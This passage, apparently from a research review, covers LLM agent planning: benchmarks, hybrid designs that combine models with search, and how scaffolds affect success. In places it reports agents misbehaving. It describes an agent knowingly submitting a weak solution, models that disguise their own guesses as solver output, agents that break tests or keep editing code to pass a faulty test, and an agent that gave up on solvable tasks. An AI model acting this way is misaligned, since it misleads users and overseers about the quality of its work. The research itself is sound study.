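Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because the problems differ too much in difficulty. With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable problems in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' benchmark, while GPT-4.1, a later model, solved under 6% of the problems in Corrêa and colleagues' benchmark. The older models struggled even when a problem needed only a few steps.

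Their mistakes suggest why reasoning training helps. Of the failed offline plans, 89% contained an action that was impossible when its turn came, such as loading a truck that had already left. The model had lost track of the state. A reasoning model can write down what changes after each step before it commits to an answer, and Gemini 3 Pro appears to do something like this. Bohnet and colleagues found that, for the problems it solved, the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step. This evidence is indirect because they saw only token counts and summaries of the reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues also think reasoning training is the likely cause of the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

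Kambhampati's argument thus described the models of its time fairly well, but it doesn't hold for the best reasoning models when they plan offline. Corrêa and colleagues' results can't show whether these models also avoid the other faults that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the models never acted, so they couldn't act too soon or fail to check the state. The benchmark also gave credit only for valid plans, not for recognising that a problem was impossible.

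### Newer models that plan while acting

Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, put OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in a ReAct loop with a simulated robot arm. The agent could look up the rules, query the state, move blocks, and use a tool that checked a complete plan and described the first error. The older agents had no such plan checker. The o3 agent was also instructed to query the state and plan before acting. With one attempt at each problem, it solved eight of ten basic Blocksworld problems, seven of ten that required moving blocks out of the way first, and six of ten in which it could see only the top two blocks of each stack.

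*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares cautious and bold planning, using three recent models that include Gemini 3 Flash. In one setting, an agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only through connections it has seen. A bold agent guesses the rest of the map, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when it runs into a wall.

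Both kinds of agent found the coin about equally often, but the bold ones made many more impossible moves. When the researchers supplied accurate statistics about the maps, such as that room 3 lay west of room 8 in 83% of them, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious ones. An impossible move in this test only used up an attempt, but under Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' rules, the first wrong guess would have ended the run.

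A third study suggests that the next few steps of a task are easier to plan than the whole task. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for either a complete plan or the next one to three actions in a partly finished task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct on 64% of the complete plans and 77% of the next steps, and GPT-5 on 75% and 77%. But the partly finished tasks came from runs that had passed the researchers' checks, whereas a real agent also has to continue after its own bad choices. The grader was also a language model, which is less reliable than a validator.

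### Recognising that no plan exists

Suppose the road from Dover to London is shut and the courier has no other way into the city. With the other roads open and the ferry running, the van and the parcel can be arranged in 20 ways. A search program can prove that no plan exists by checking all 20 and finding that the parcel is never in London.

The older language models almost never labelled a problem unsolvable, whether or not it was. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' test, they correctly identified unsolvable problems in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and more than a third of those successes came from one problem in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up. They wrongly labelled a solvable problem unsolvable only once in 1,440 runs. A model that simply used the label more often would therefore have scored better on the unsolvable problems without understanding them any better.

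Early reasoning models sometimes misjudged whether a planning problem had a solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable. Goebel and Zips found that o1 sometimes concluded that a solvable problem had no solution.

The o3 agent did much better and recognised all ten of the impossible problems that Jobs and colleagues gave it. It can't have learned that they were impossible from its plan checker, which could show that a particular plan fails but not that every plan does. But the agent also gave up on some solvable problems, so its perfect score may partly reflect a readiness to stop after a few rejected plans.

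Larger studies of newer models use everyday tool tasks, for which no formal model can prove that a task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran solvable tasks with several strong models, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked a sample agreed that about 94% of it was now impossible. Each model was told to judge whether a task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 still went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 54.6%, although DeepSeek had completed more of the original tasks. Evidently, a model that completes more tasks isn't always better at recognizing impossible ones. Turning on a model's reasoning mode improved detection.

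Models also recognise some kinds of impossible task better than others. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of the contradictory tasks but 16% of those from which the researchers had removed a tool. A model can spot a contradiction by reading the request, but it can notice a missing tool only after working out which tools the task needs.

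*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the model should act on one task and hold back on the other. On average, the models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that didn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on both tasks in 59.5% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was correct on 91.7% of the tasks that called for action but only 43.6% of the others, so a test with only solvable tasks would have made it look like one of the most dependable planners.

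## Systems that combine a language model with search

A language model can work from a request in ordinary language but may write an invalid plan, while a search program returns only valid plans but needs a formally stated problem. Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both by combining language models with search programs or plan checkers, and they divide the work in four main ways.

### Searching over steps that a model proposes

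Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a search around GPT-4. The designer decides how large each step (or "thought") should be, how the model proposes and rates steps, and which procedure searches through them. One test was the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
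2. GPT-4 rates whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24: "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The procedure keeps the five options with the best ratings and drops the rest.
4. The same steps produce a second equation (10 − 4 = 6) and a third (4 × 6 = 24).

GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 difficult games with search, compared with 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already failed after the first equation.

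Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, applied tree search to agents that act. Their system, LATS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to pick a branch. The model proposes several actions, the environment carries them out, and the model scores the results. After a failed attempt, the model also writes a note for later attempts, as in Reflexion. With GPT-3.5, LATS doubled ReAct's score on questions that require combining facts from several documents. But LATS has to be able to return to earlier states. This is easy when the environment is only text, but a courier agent that has sent a van onto one ferry can't undo that to try another.

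In both systems, the model suggests and rates the steps, while the designer's procedure decides which to pursue and when to go back. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues deny that Tree of Thoughts has any deep connection to search-based agents. They see its tree as a way to generate varied prompts, and argue that any guarantee comes from an external check of the answer. They are right about the guarantee, because the only solution can be lost if the model wrongly rates a step "impossible". But the procedure compares partial solutions and abandons the worse ones, so it seems fair to call it a search.

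A more recent system, *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also lets the model direct the search, with no fixed rule for when to go deeper, go back or stop. The scaffold saves the agent's progress at intervals, together with a short summary by the model. The model reads all the summaries, chooses a point to resume from, and writes an instruction for what to do there. The scaffold then restores the agent's progress and files to that point, and the same model continues the work.

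After training, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. FoldAgent, another system for managing long tasks, was trained from the same initial model and solved 43.3%. On 150 research questions, TreeFlex scored 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for a ReAct agent.

### Checking whole plans

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a different design, LLM-Modulo, in which the model writes a complete plan and other software checks it. Suppose the courier model generates a plan to load the van and take the motorway to Calais. The validator VAL compares the plan with a PDDL description of the problem and finds that the second action is impossible because the road is shut. The scaffold sends this error back to the model, which then generates a route through Lille. The van leaves only when VAL accepts the whole plan.

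A checker's feedback can be just "try again", or it can list every error or suggest a repair. A system can use several checkers, such as one for the route and one for the budget. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model judge style, but they don't trust it to judge correctness.

The system is sound if its checkers are sound. Its completeness depends on the model, because the system can't find a plan the model never proposes. With VAL's feedback, accuracy rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. In the disguised Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy reached only about 10%.

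GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. If each round were an independent guess with a one-in-three chance of success, it would solve about 99.8% of them within 15 rounds (1 − (2/3)¹⁵). The actual figure was 82%, which suggests that the model kept failing on some problems despite the feedback.

Travel planning was harder still. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo produced a trip that met every requirement in 20.6% of cases.

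### Translating a request for a planner

A language model can also leave the planning to a conventional planner and only translate the user's request into PDDL. Suppose the user writes, "Have the van take the parcel from Paris to London." The designer has already written the domain file, with actions for loading, unloading, driving and taking the ferry. Tracking software supplies the initial state, in which the motorway is shut. The model has to write only the goal:

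```
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

The planner finds the six-action plan from before, which takes the parcel through Lille. But the sentence is about what the van should do, and a careless translation might be:

```
(:goal (at van1 london))
```

The planner now returns four actions: drive to Lille, drive to Calais, take the ferry, and drive to London. VAL accepts this plan, and no shorter one exists, but the van arrives in London without the parcel, which is still in Paris.

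*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this kind of error occurs. Its software checks whether the model's PDDL describes the same initial state and goal as a correct version, even if the two are written differently. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% matched the user's description, so around 70% were solvable but wrong.

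Newer models do much better, at least when they translate only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that employees of their company had written in everyday language. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the given domain file, so the correct response was to decline. The models wrote a PDDL goal anyway in 18 of these 270 cases (45 goals for each of six models). For example, our domain file cannot represent time, so a model that translates a goal containing "by Friday" as `(at parcel1 london)` has dropped the deadline without saying so.

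The model can also fail to translate long problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that standard test descriptions often match the PDDL almost line by line, which makes translation look easier than it is. One sentence about hundreds of parcels may require thousands of lines of PDDL. They had the model write a short program that generates the PDDL, which improved results on complex problems.

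### Writing code for a planner to use

If the problem is already in PDDL, a language model can still help the planner search faster. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used this method:

1. They gave a model the domain file, two example tasks and sample heuristics for other domains. They asked it for a Python function that estimates the number of actions left to the goal.
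2. They sent the same prompt 25 times to get 25 candidates.
3. A planner tried each candidate on training tasks, and they kept the one that solved the most.
4. The planner used that heuristic on every new task in the domain, without calling the model again.

For the parcel, a model might write a function that adds the distance from the van to the parcel, the distance from the parcel to London, and two actions for loading and unloading. If the van has driven to Lille without the parcel, the function returns 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, which is correct, whereas the general-purpose heuristic in the earlier example gave 6.

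With heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks. It solved 243 using the heuristic from the FF planner. The best traditional heuristic, run in a much faster planner, solved 324. The model's heuristics did worse than FF's in Floortile, where they solved four tasks and FF's solved ten. A bad heuristic can slow the search or lead it to a longer plan, but it can't make the planner return an invalid one.

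*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model for much more. Its agent does household tasks in simulated homes where it can see only part of its surroundings. The model translates the instruction into conditions, such as "the mug is on the table", and suggests where to look for objects the agent hasn't found. It also writes Python functions that define when each type of action is possible and what it does. An A* search then uses these functions to find a plan, while the model removes actions that seem pointless, such as closing a cupboard immediately after opening it.

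The table compares TESS with a ReAct agent, both using models from the GPT-4.1 family. ALFWorld is the text-based household game from the original ReAct experiments.

| Test | ReAct success | TESS success |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, familiar tasks and objects | 55.2% | 85.1% |
| VirtualHome, new objects | 21.7% | 71.4% |
| VirtualHome, new types of task | 53.7% | 74.7% |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 82.8% | 96.4% |
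| ALFWorld, new settings | 80.6% | 98.5% |

Few failures came from translation errors. Replacing the model's goal conditions with the correct ones raised overall success in VirtualHome only from 80% to 82%.

Xu and colleagues write that their approach can in theory guarantee correct and optimal plans if the model of the world is reliable. The version they tested gives up part of that guarantee. It estimates that each unmet condition will take three more actions, though one is sometimes enough, so A* may miss the shortest plan. The model may also remove an action that the plan needs. They acknowledge that TESS can't explicitly recognise an unsolvable task.

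### Who makes the decisions in a combined system

The table shows who typically makes each planning decision in the four designs. "Model" means the language model.

| Decision | Search over the model's steps | Checker for the model's plans | Translation into PDDL | Heuristic written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | User | User or designer | User, as the model interprets the request | User or designer |
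| Subgoals | Model proposes, procedure selects | Model | Planner | Planner |
| Available actions | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Assumed effects | Model, unless the environment shows them | Designer, in the checker's description | Designer | Designer |
| Next action | Model proposes, procedure selects | Model, if the checker accepts | Planner | Planner |
| Revision | Procedure, using the model's scores | Checker demands it, model rewrites | Designer's software restarts the planner | Designer's software restarts the planner |
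| When to stop or ask | Designer's rules | Checker accepts, or rounds run out | Planner finds a plan, or the model declines to translate | Planner finds a plan |

TESS differs from the agents in the two right-hand columns because its language model also writes the assumed effects of actions. MuZero also learned what its actions do, but TESS represents these effects as Python functions, which people can read and correct.

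Combining a language model with search can shift decisions from the model to a planner or to the designer. When a planner chooses the next action, the language model decides less, but the agent as a whole has just as much planning autonomy because the planner is part of it. When the designer specifies what every action does, the agent has less autonomy because it no longer works out those effects itself. An LLM-based agent that guesses the effects of a shell command therefore has more planning autonomy than one that must use the effects listed in a domain file, though the guess may be wrong.

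The guarantee still covers only the problem as stated, which may not be the problem the user had in mind, as the mistranslated parcel goal shows. In the translation design, the language model chooses none of the van's actions, but if it mistranslates one sentence, the van can end up driving to London empty.

### Does a reasoning model search in its own text?

A reasoning model arguably needs no separate search program, because it can try out options in its own text and abandon the bad ones. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) calls this "in-context search" and says that it emerges when developers train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe how developers also use tree search to find good lines of reasoning and then train models on them, much as AlphaZero's network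 learned from its own searches.

The most direct evidence comes from models that were supposed to leave the search to other software. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to translate puzzles, schedules and planning problems into programs without solving them. In 85% of cases, the models still assigned, tested or ruled out possible values in their reasoning, and in 77% they reached a complete answer. For meeting schedules, the amount of this kind of reasoning text nearly tripled from the smallest third of problems to the largest third, as one would expect if the models were searching.

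Models can also do something like search without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a small model that processes a question repeatedly inside the network before answering. It often leaned towards one answer after considering several, and in 32% of cases it then switched to another.

Besides trying values, a systematic search keeps track of the alternatives it hasn't explored and can establish that none are left. Amonkar and colleagues counted any passage that tested a value, so their count would include a single guess followed by a check. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) argues that reasoning models typically commit to a line of thought without comparing it with others. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that shortcuts can produce the same answers as a search, so correct answers don't show that a model searched.

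Bohnet and colleagues found that in Blocksworld, the length of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grew only in proportion to the length of the shortest plan. This too looks more like carrying out a known method than searching broadly, because the number of branches in a search usually grows much faster than the length of the plan.

Explicit search can still outperform newer reasoning models on some tasks. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026), which tests inference to a likely explanation, reports that a designed search procedure using older, smaller models did substantially better than the newer ones.

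Reasoning models appear to do some searching, but without the bookkeeping that makes a search program complete. The model decides which option to try and when to give up, whereas Tree of Thoughts assigns those decisions to a search procedure.

This habit can also undermine a system that relies on separate software to guarantee its results. In Amonkar and colleagues' tests, 9% of the programs that ran had taken at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 programs only printed an answer the model had already worked out. The output of such a program looks like a solver's but is no more reliable than the model. Hiding the problem's actual values from the models until the program ran removed 97% of the solving from their reasoning without reducing accuracy.

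## How much of an agent's success comes from its scaffold

In most LLM-based agents, the scaffold is only a loop, a prompt and some tools, with no search program. Researchers measure how much the scaffold contributes by changing it while keeping the model and the tasks the same. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in one scaffold and 60 in another, the second scaffold raises the success rate by ten percentage points. The result is always relative to another scaffold, because a model can't act without one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that comparisons that also change the model can't separate its contribution from the scaffold's.

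These experiments measure success, which is only indirect evidence of planning autonomy. Suppose a new scaffold helps the courier agent deliver more parcels. Its designer may have written the best route into the prompt, which leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, or repaired a road tool that returned garbled text, which leaves it the same decisions to make. Either change could add ten points to the agent's score. *Position* (2026) similarly criticizes coding benchmarks for combining the effects of the model, scaffold and environment into a single score that doesn't show what each contributed.

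### Specialised coding scaffolds against simpler ones

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, runs most of its tests in two general-purpose scaffolds. Sceptics have asked whether its agents would do better in commercial products that companies have spent years refining for programming. In February 2026, a METR researcher compared four scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is the basic agent loop.
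- **Triframe** adds deliberation before every action. One subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the action with the highest rating.
- **Codex** is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files.
- **Claude Code** is also a loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps.

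Codex and Claude Code have much more elaborate prompts than the other two, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also tuned its scaffold for its own models.

METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can probably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. To estimate how much chance could explain the differences, METR used bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the test results that repeat some results and leave out others. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were almost even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe usually came out ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant.

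When the researcher gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary estimate of its time horizon barely changed. A fairer test of Codex might have used GPT-5-Codex, the model OpenAI trained for it. The tests also had no user for the agent to talk to, whereas people who use these products often check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more "if you want".

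In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and recognised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway rather than try another approach. A METR researcher suspects that the model strongly tends to tick items off a list and avoids unticking them. The agent decided not to revise, but the designer's instruction to keep a list may have pushed it towards that decision.

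### Larger gaps on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

One of the three scaffolds was a ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model lists the next steps in one role, carries them out in a second, and judges the answer in a third. If the rater rejects the answer, the planner revises the plan. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, a planner without access to tools fixes the whole plan in advance.

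The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software defect had ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 points |
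| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, the gap at Level 1 did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap. One explanation is that the easy Level 1 questions left Opus little room to improve. GPT-5.5 fits the prediction better, because it had the highest ReAct score and gained the least from the other scaffolds, but models from different companies differ in many other ways.

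The Opus gap could be smaller in normal use, because Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs. Without that mode, a scaffold that makes a model write a plan and check its answer may supply what the model would otherwise have done by itself.

The ReAct agents also had different tools. They used an interactive web browser and had no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had an editor and a search tool. Part of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than the planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores differed by only about one point between them. But Haiku's differed by 26 and Gemini's by 11, so how a scaffold organises planning can matter a great deal even with the same tools. Haiku did worse with a fixed plan than with no plan, perhaps because the plans it wrote without looking anything up were poor.

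The software defect ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the planning scaffolds. If these runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Excluding them doubles the gap to 28 points, but this assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. If the defect occurred more often on hard questions, the true gap is between these two figures.

Starace also reports that agents in the planning scaffolds recovered more often after a tool failed. At Level 2, the average recovery rate was 57% with a planner, actor and rater, compared with 38% in ReAct. However, the 57% is an average over models that includes a 100% rate for Haiku from a single run.

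### Similar success at very different cost

The scaffold often has more effect on how many tokens a coding agent uses per solved task than on how many tasks it solves. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ICML 2026). For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most eight percentage points (four tasks). The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

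With only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in success. It did show that each scaffold had its own pattern of failure, whichever model ran in it. Agents in Goose mostly failed through faulty reasoning. In OpenHands, they failed to verify their work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode, they kept using turns without acting until time ran out.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use for one of the models, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and twice as many in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three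 scaffolds.

Success rates also don't always show the damage an agent does. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of requests to change the same program. In 26% of its chains in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that it was supposed to keep working. In three richer scaffolds, the share was 36% to 62%.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that records accuracy and cost for 18 models. They compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. One specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate on a scientific programming benchmark, but another, used on GAIA, helped some models and hurt others.

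Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that the benchmark and the price of the run explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold explained more of the remainder than adding the model did, which seems to contradict the scaffold's tiny share in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. But stronger models usually cost more, so including the price probably already removes some of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the tasks. Gundlach and colleagues note that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they chose as the baseline, and they call the analysis a first pass.

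### How all these results can be true

Barbaste and colleagues suggest a curve relating scaffolding to success that would reconcile many of the findings. Without a loop and a tool, an agent can do nothing. Adding a few basic parts, such as a shell and a way to edit files, raises success steeply. After that the curve flattens, and further work on the scaffold mainly improves safety and convenience. They offer this as an intuition and haven't tested it.

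If the curve is right, METR found no clear difference because all four of its scaffolds were on the flat part. The same would apply to the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the models also ran at their highest reasoning setting. Starace's ReAct agents may have been on the steep part, because they lacked both reasoning and some of the tools.

The flat part may also begin earlier for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores for programming agents:

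| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |

These scores are only suggestive, because they come from different research groups and the last row mixes two models. GPT-4o scored highest with Agentless, a workflow that takes the model through fixed steps, and lowest with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own actions. The designer could therefore raise GPT-4o's success by letting it make fewer decisions. *Mingbird* (2026) also cites Agentless as evidence that a deliberately narrow scaffold can beat more agent-like ones.

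An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. A study that *Mingbird* cites tested 66 configurations of strong models and found that the models' ranking reversed from one scaffold to another. Training is one likely cause, since the experiments with OpenHands and mini-swe-agent showed that a model trained on runs from one scaffold can lose more than half its score in another.

METR's result also doesn't prove that its scaffolds were equally good, because a test can miss a real difference if the results vary too much from task to task. The evidence so far suggests that a strong reasoning model needs only a modest scaffold for programming, but we can conclude much less from it about other kinds of work.

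### Changing the plan in the prompt

These comparisons all change many things at once. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) changed only the plan in the prompt of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The plan tells the model to fix a bug in four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study ran four models on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified with this plan removed, reordered, extended or repeated.

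To measure how closely an agent followed a plan, they calculated three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first appeared in the right sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of phases that were in the plan, in the run or in both. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

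The overall score is the cube root of coverage × order × fidelity. An agent that navigates, patches and submits has coverage of 2/4, order of 2/4 and fidelity of 4/4, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. That looks high for an agent that skipped half the plan, so the scores are more useful for comparing agents than as the percentage of the plan each one followed.

The models differed widely in how closely they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small, a small coding model, followed the phases in order but added others, such as running the program's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely on bugs they fixed than on bugs they didn't, but the other two models showed no reliable difference.

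| Change to the plan | What happened to success |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | Fell for all four models, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Remove the reproduction phase | Fell for all four |
| Remove the validation phase | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
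| Add a summary at the end | Hardly changed, except for a large fall with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing the bug | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, barely changed for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Rose for all four |

Some of DeepSeek-R1's failures had little to do with planning. The model wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues when the plan lacked the reproduction phase and on 413 when the plan included a summary. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether the plans were good.

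Without a plan, the agents relied on patterns learned in training. Devstral-small still went through roughly the standard four phases, while the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. Removing the plan from the prompt therefore doesn't always make the agent work out its own subgoals, because the model may have learned the same plan in training.

Putting a plan in the prompt doesn't determine the agent's subgoals either. When instructed to patch first, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug before patching. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a prescribed order that doesn't suit their way of working. In these runs, the designer proposed the subgoals, but the model determined whether they were followed.

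Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In many of these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Some of these successes were probably luck, since results also varied between identical runs, and the models may have memorized some of the solutions during training.

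The regular reminders raised success rates for all four models, but made only DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. Reminders may therefore help partly by bringing the agent's attention back to the bug, even if it doesn't carry out every phase.

### A ladder from open instruction to scripted pipeline

If scaffolds can supply part of the plan, a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much they supplied. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, propose reporting results at several levels of help, which they call a scaffold-strength ladder. They name five rungs, and for the courier these might be:

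1. **Open instruction.** "Get this parcel to London by Friday."
2. **Broad prompt.** The designer adds that road, rail and air are all worth considering.
3. **Skill list.** The agent also gets a list of guides, such as "booking a ferry" and "sending goods by rail", and may consult them.
4. **Executable skill card.** The designer supplies a detailed procedure for one method, which the agent adapts to this parcel.
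5. **Scripted pipeline.** A program carries out fixed steps and calls the model only to fill in the details.

A delivery on the first rung is evidence that the agent can find a method, while a delivery on the fourth shows only that it can carry out and adapt a method somebody gave it. Kang and colleagues consider both abilities useful but argue that scores from different rungs aren't comparable.

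Their evidence comes from an experiment in which an agent had to select 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. The agent could make ten attempts per session and saw the trained model's test scores after each one. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 under five conditions, for three sessions each. The last column shows how often the agent switched to a different type of selection method.

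| Condition | Average score | Best score | Attempts with a new type of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must justify each attempt with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

With an open instruction, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of example types. Optional help led it to consider more strategies, but it still tended to choose versions that were easy to carry out. When it had to adapt a published method, several attempts failed before it found a much better approach, which was to pick examples that were difficult for the untrained model and then remove those whose answers were probably noise.

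This is weak evidence that a heavier scaffold can raise performance. The average rose by 0.3 points, and the best score came from one session out of three. The other heavy scaffold lowered the average by 0.8 points. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that each heavy scaffold combined several requirements, so they can't tell which requirement made the difference.

The loss of autonomy is inferred from the scaffold's design rather than measured. The inference is reasonable because the designer required every attempt to begin with a published method and then go through prescribed stages. The agent still chose the method and wrote the code. It also tried more varied approaches than it had without these requirements, so losing planning autonomy doesn't necessarily make an agent's plans more repetitive.

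None of the five conditions was a scripted pipeline, so the experiment didn't test the last rung of the ladder. A single ladder also can't describe every scaffold. Claude Code's /goal command, for example, doesn't let the agent decide when to stop but lets it choose the whole route.

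## Where an agent's goals and subgoals come from

An agent needs a goal before it can plan. Users of LLM-based agents usually state the goal in a sentence or two, so the agent has to work out exactly what they want.

### From a request to a goal

Suppose a user tells the courier agent, "Get this parcel to London by Friday." That request is the given goal. The interpreted goal is what the agent takes the request to mean, such as getting the addressee's signature before 5 p.m. on Friday. Subgoals are intermediate results the agent decides to pursue, such as a booked place on Thursday's ferry. Training may also have given the model aims that nobody stated for this job, such as finishing quickly.

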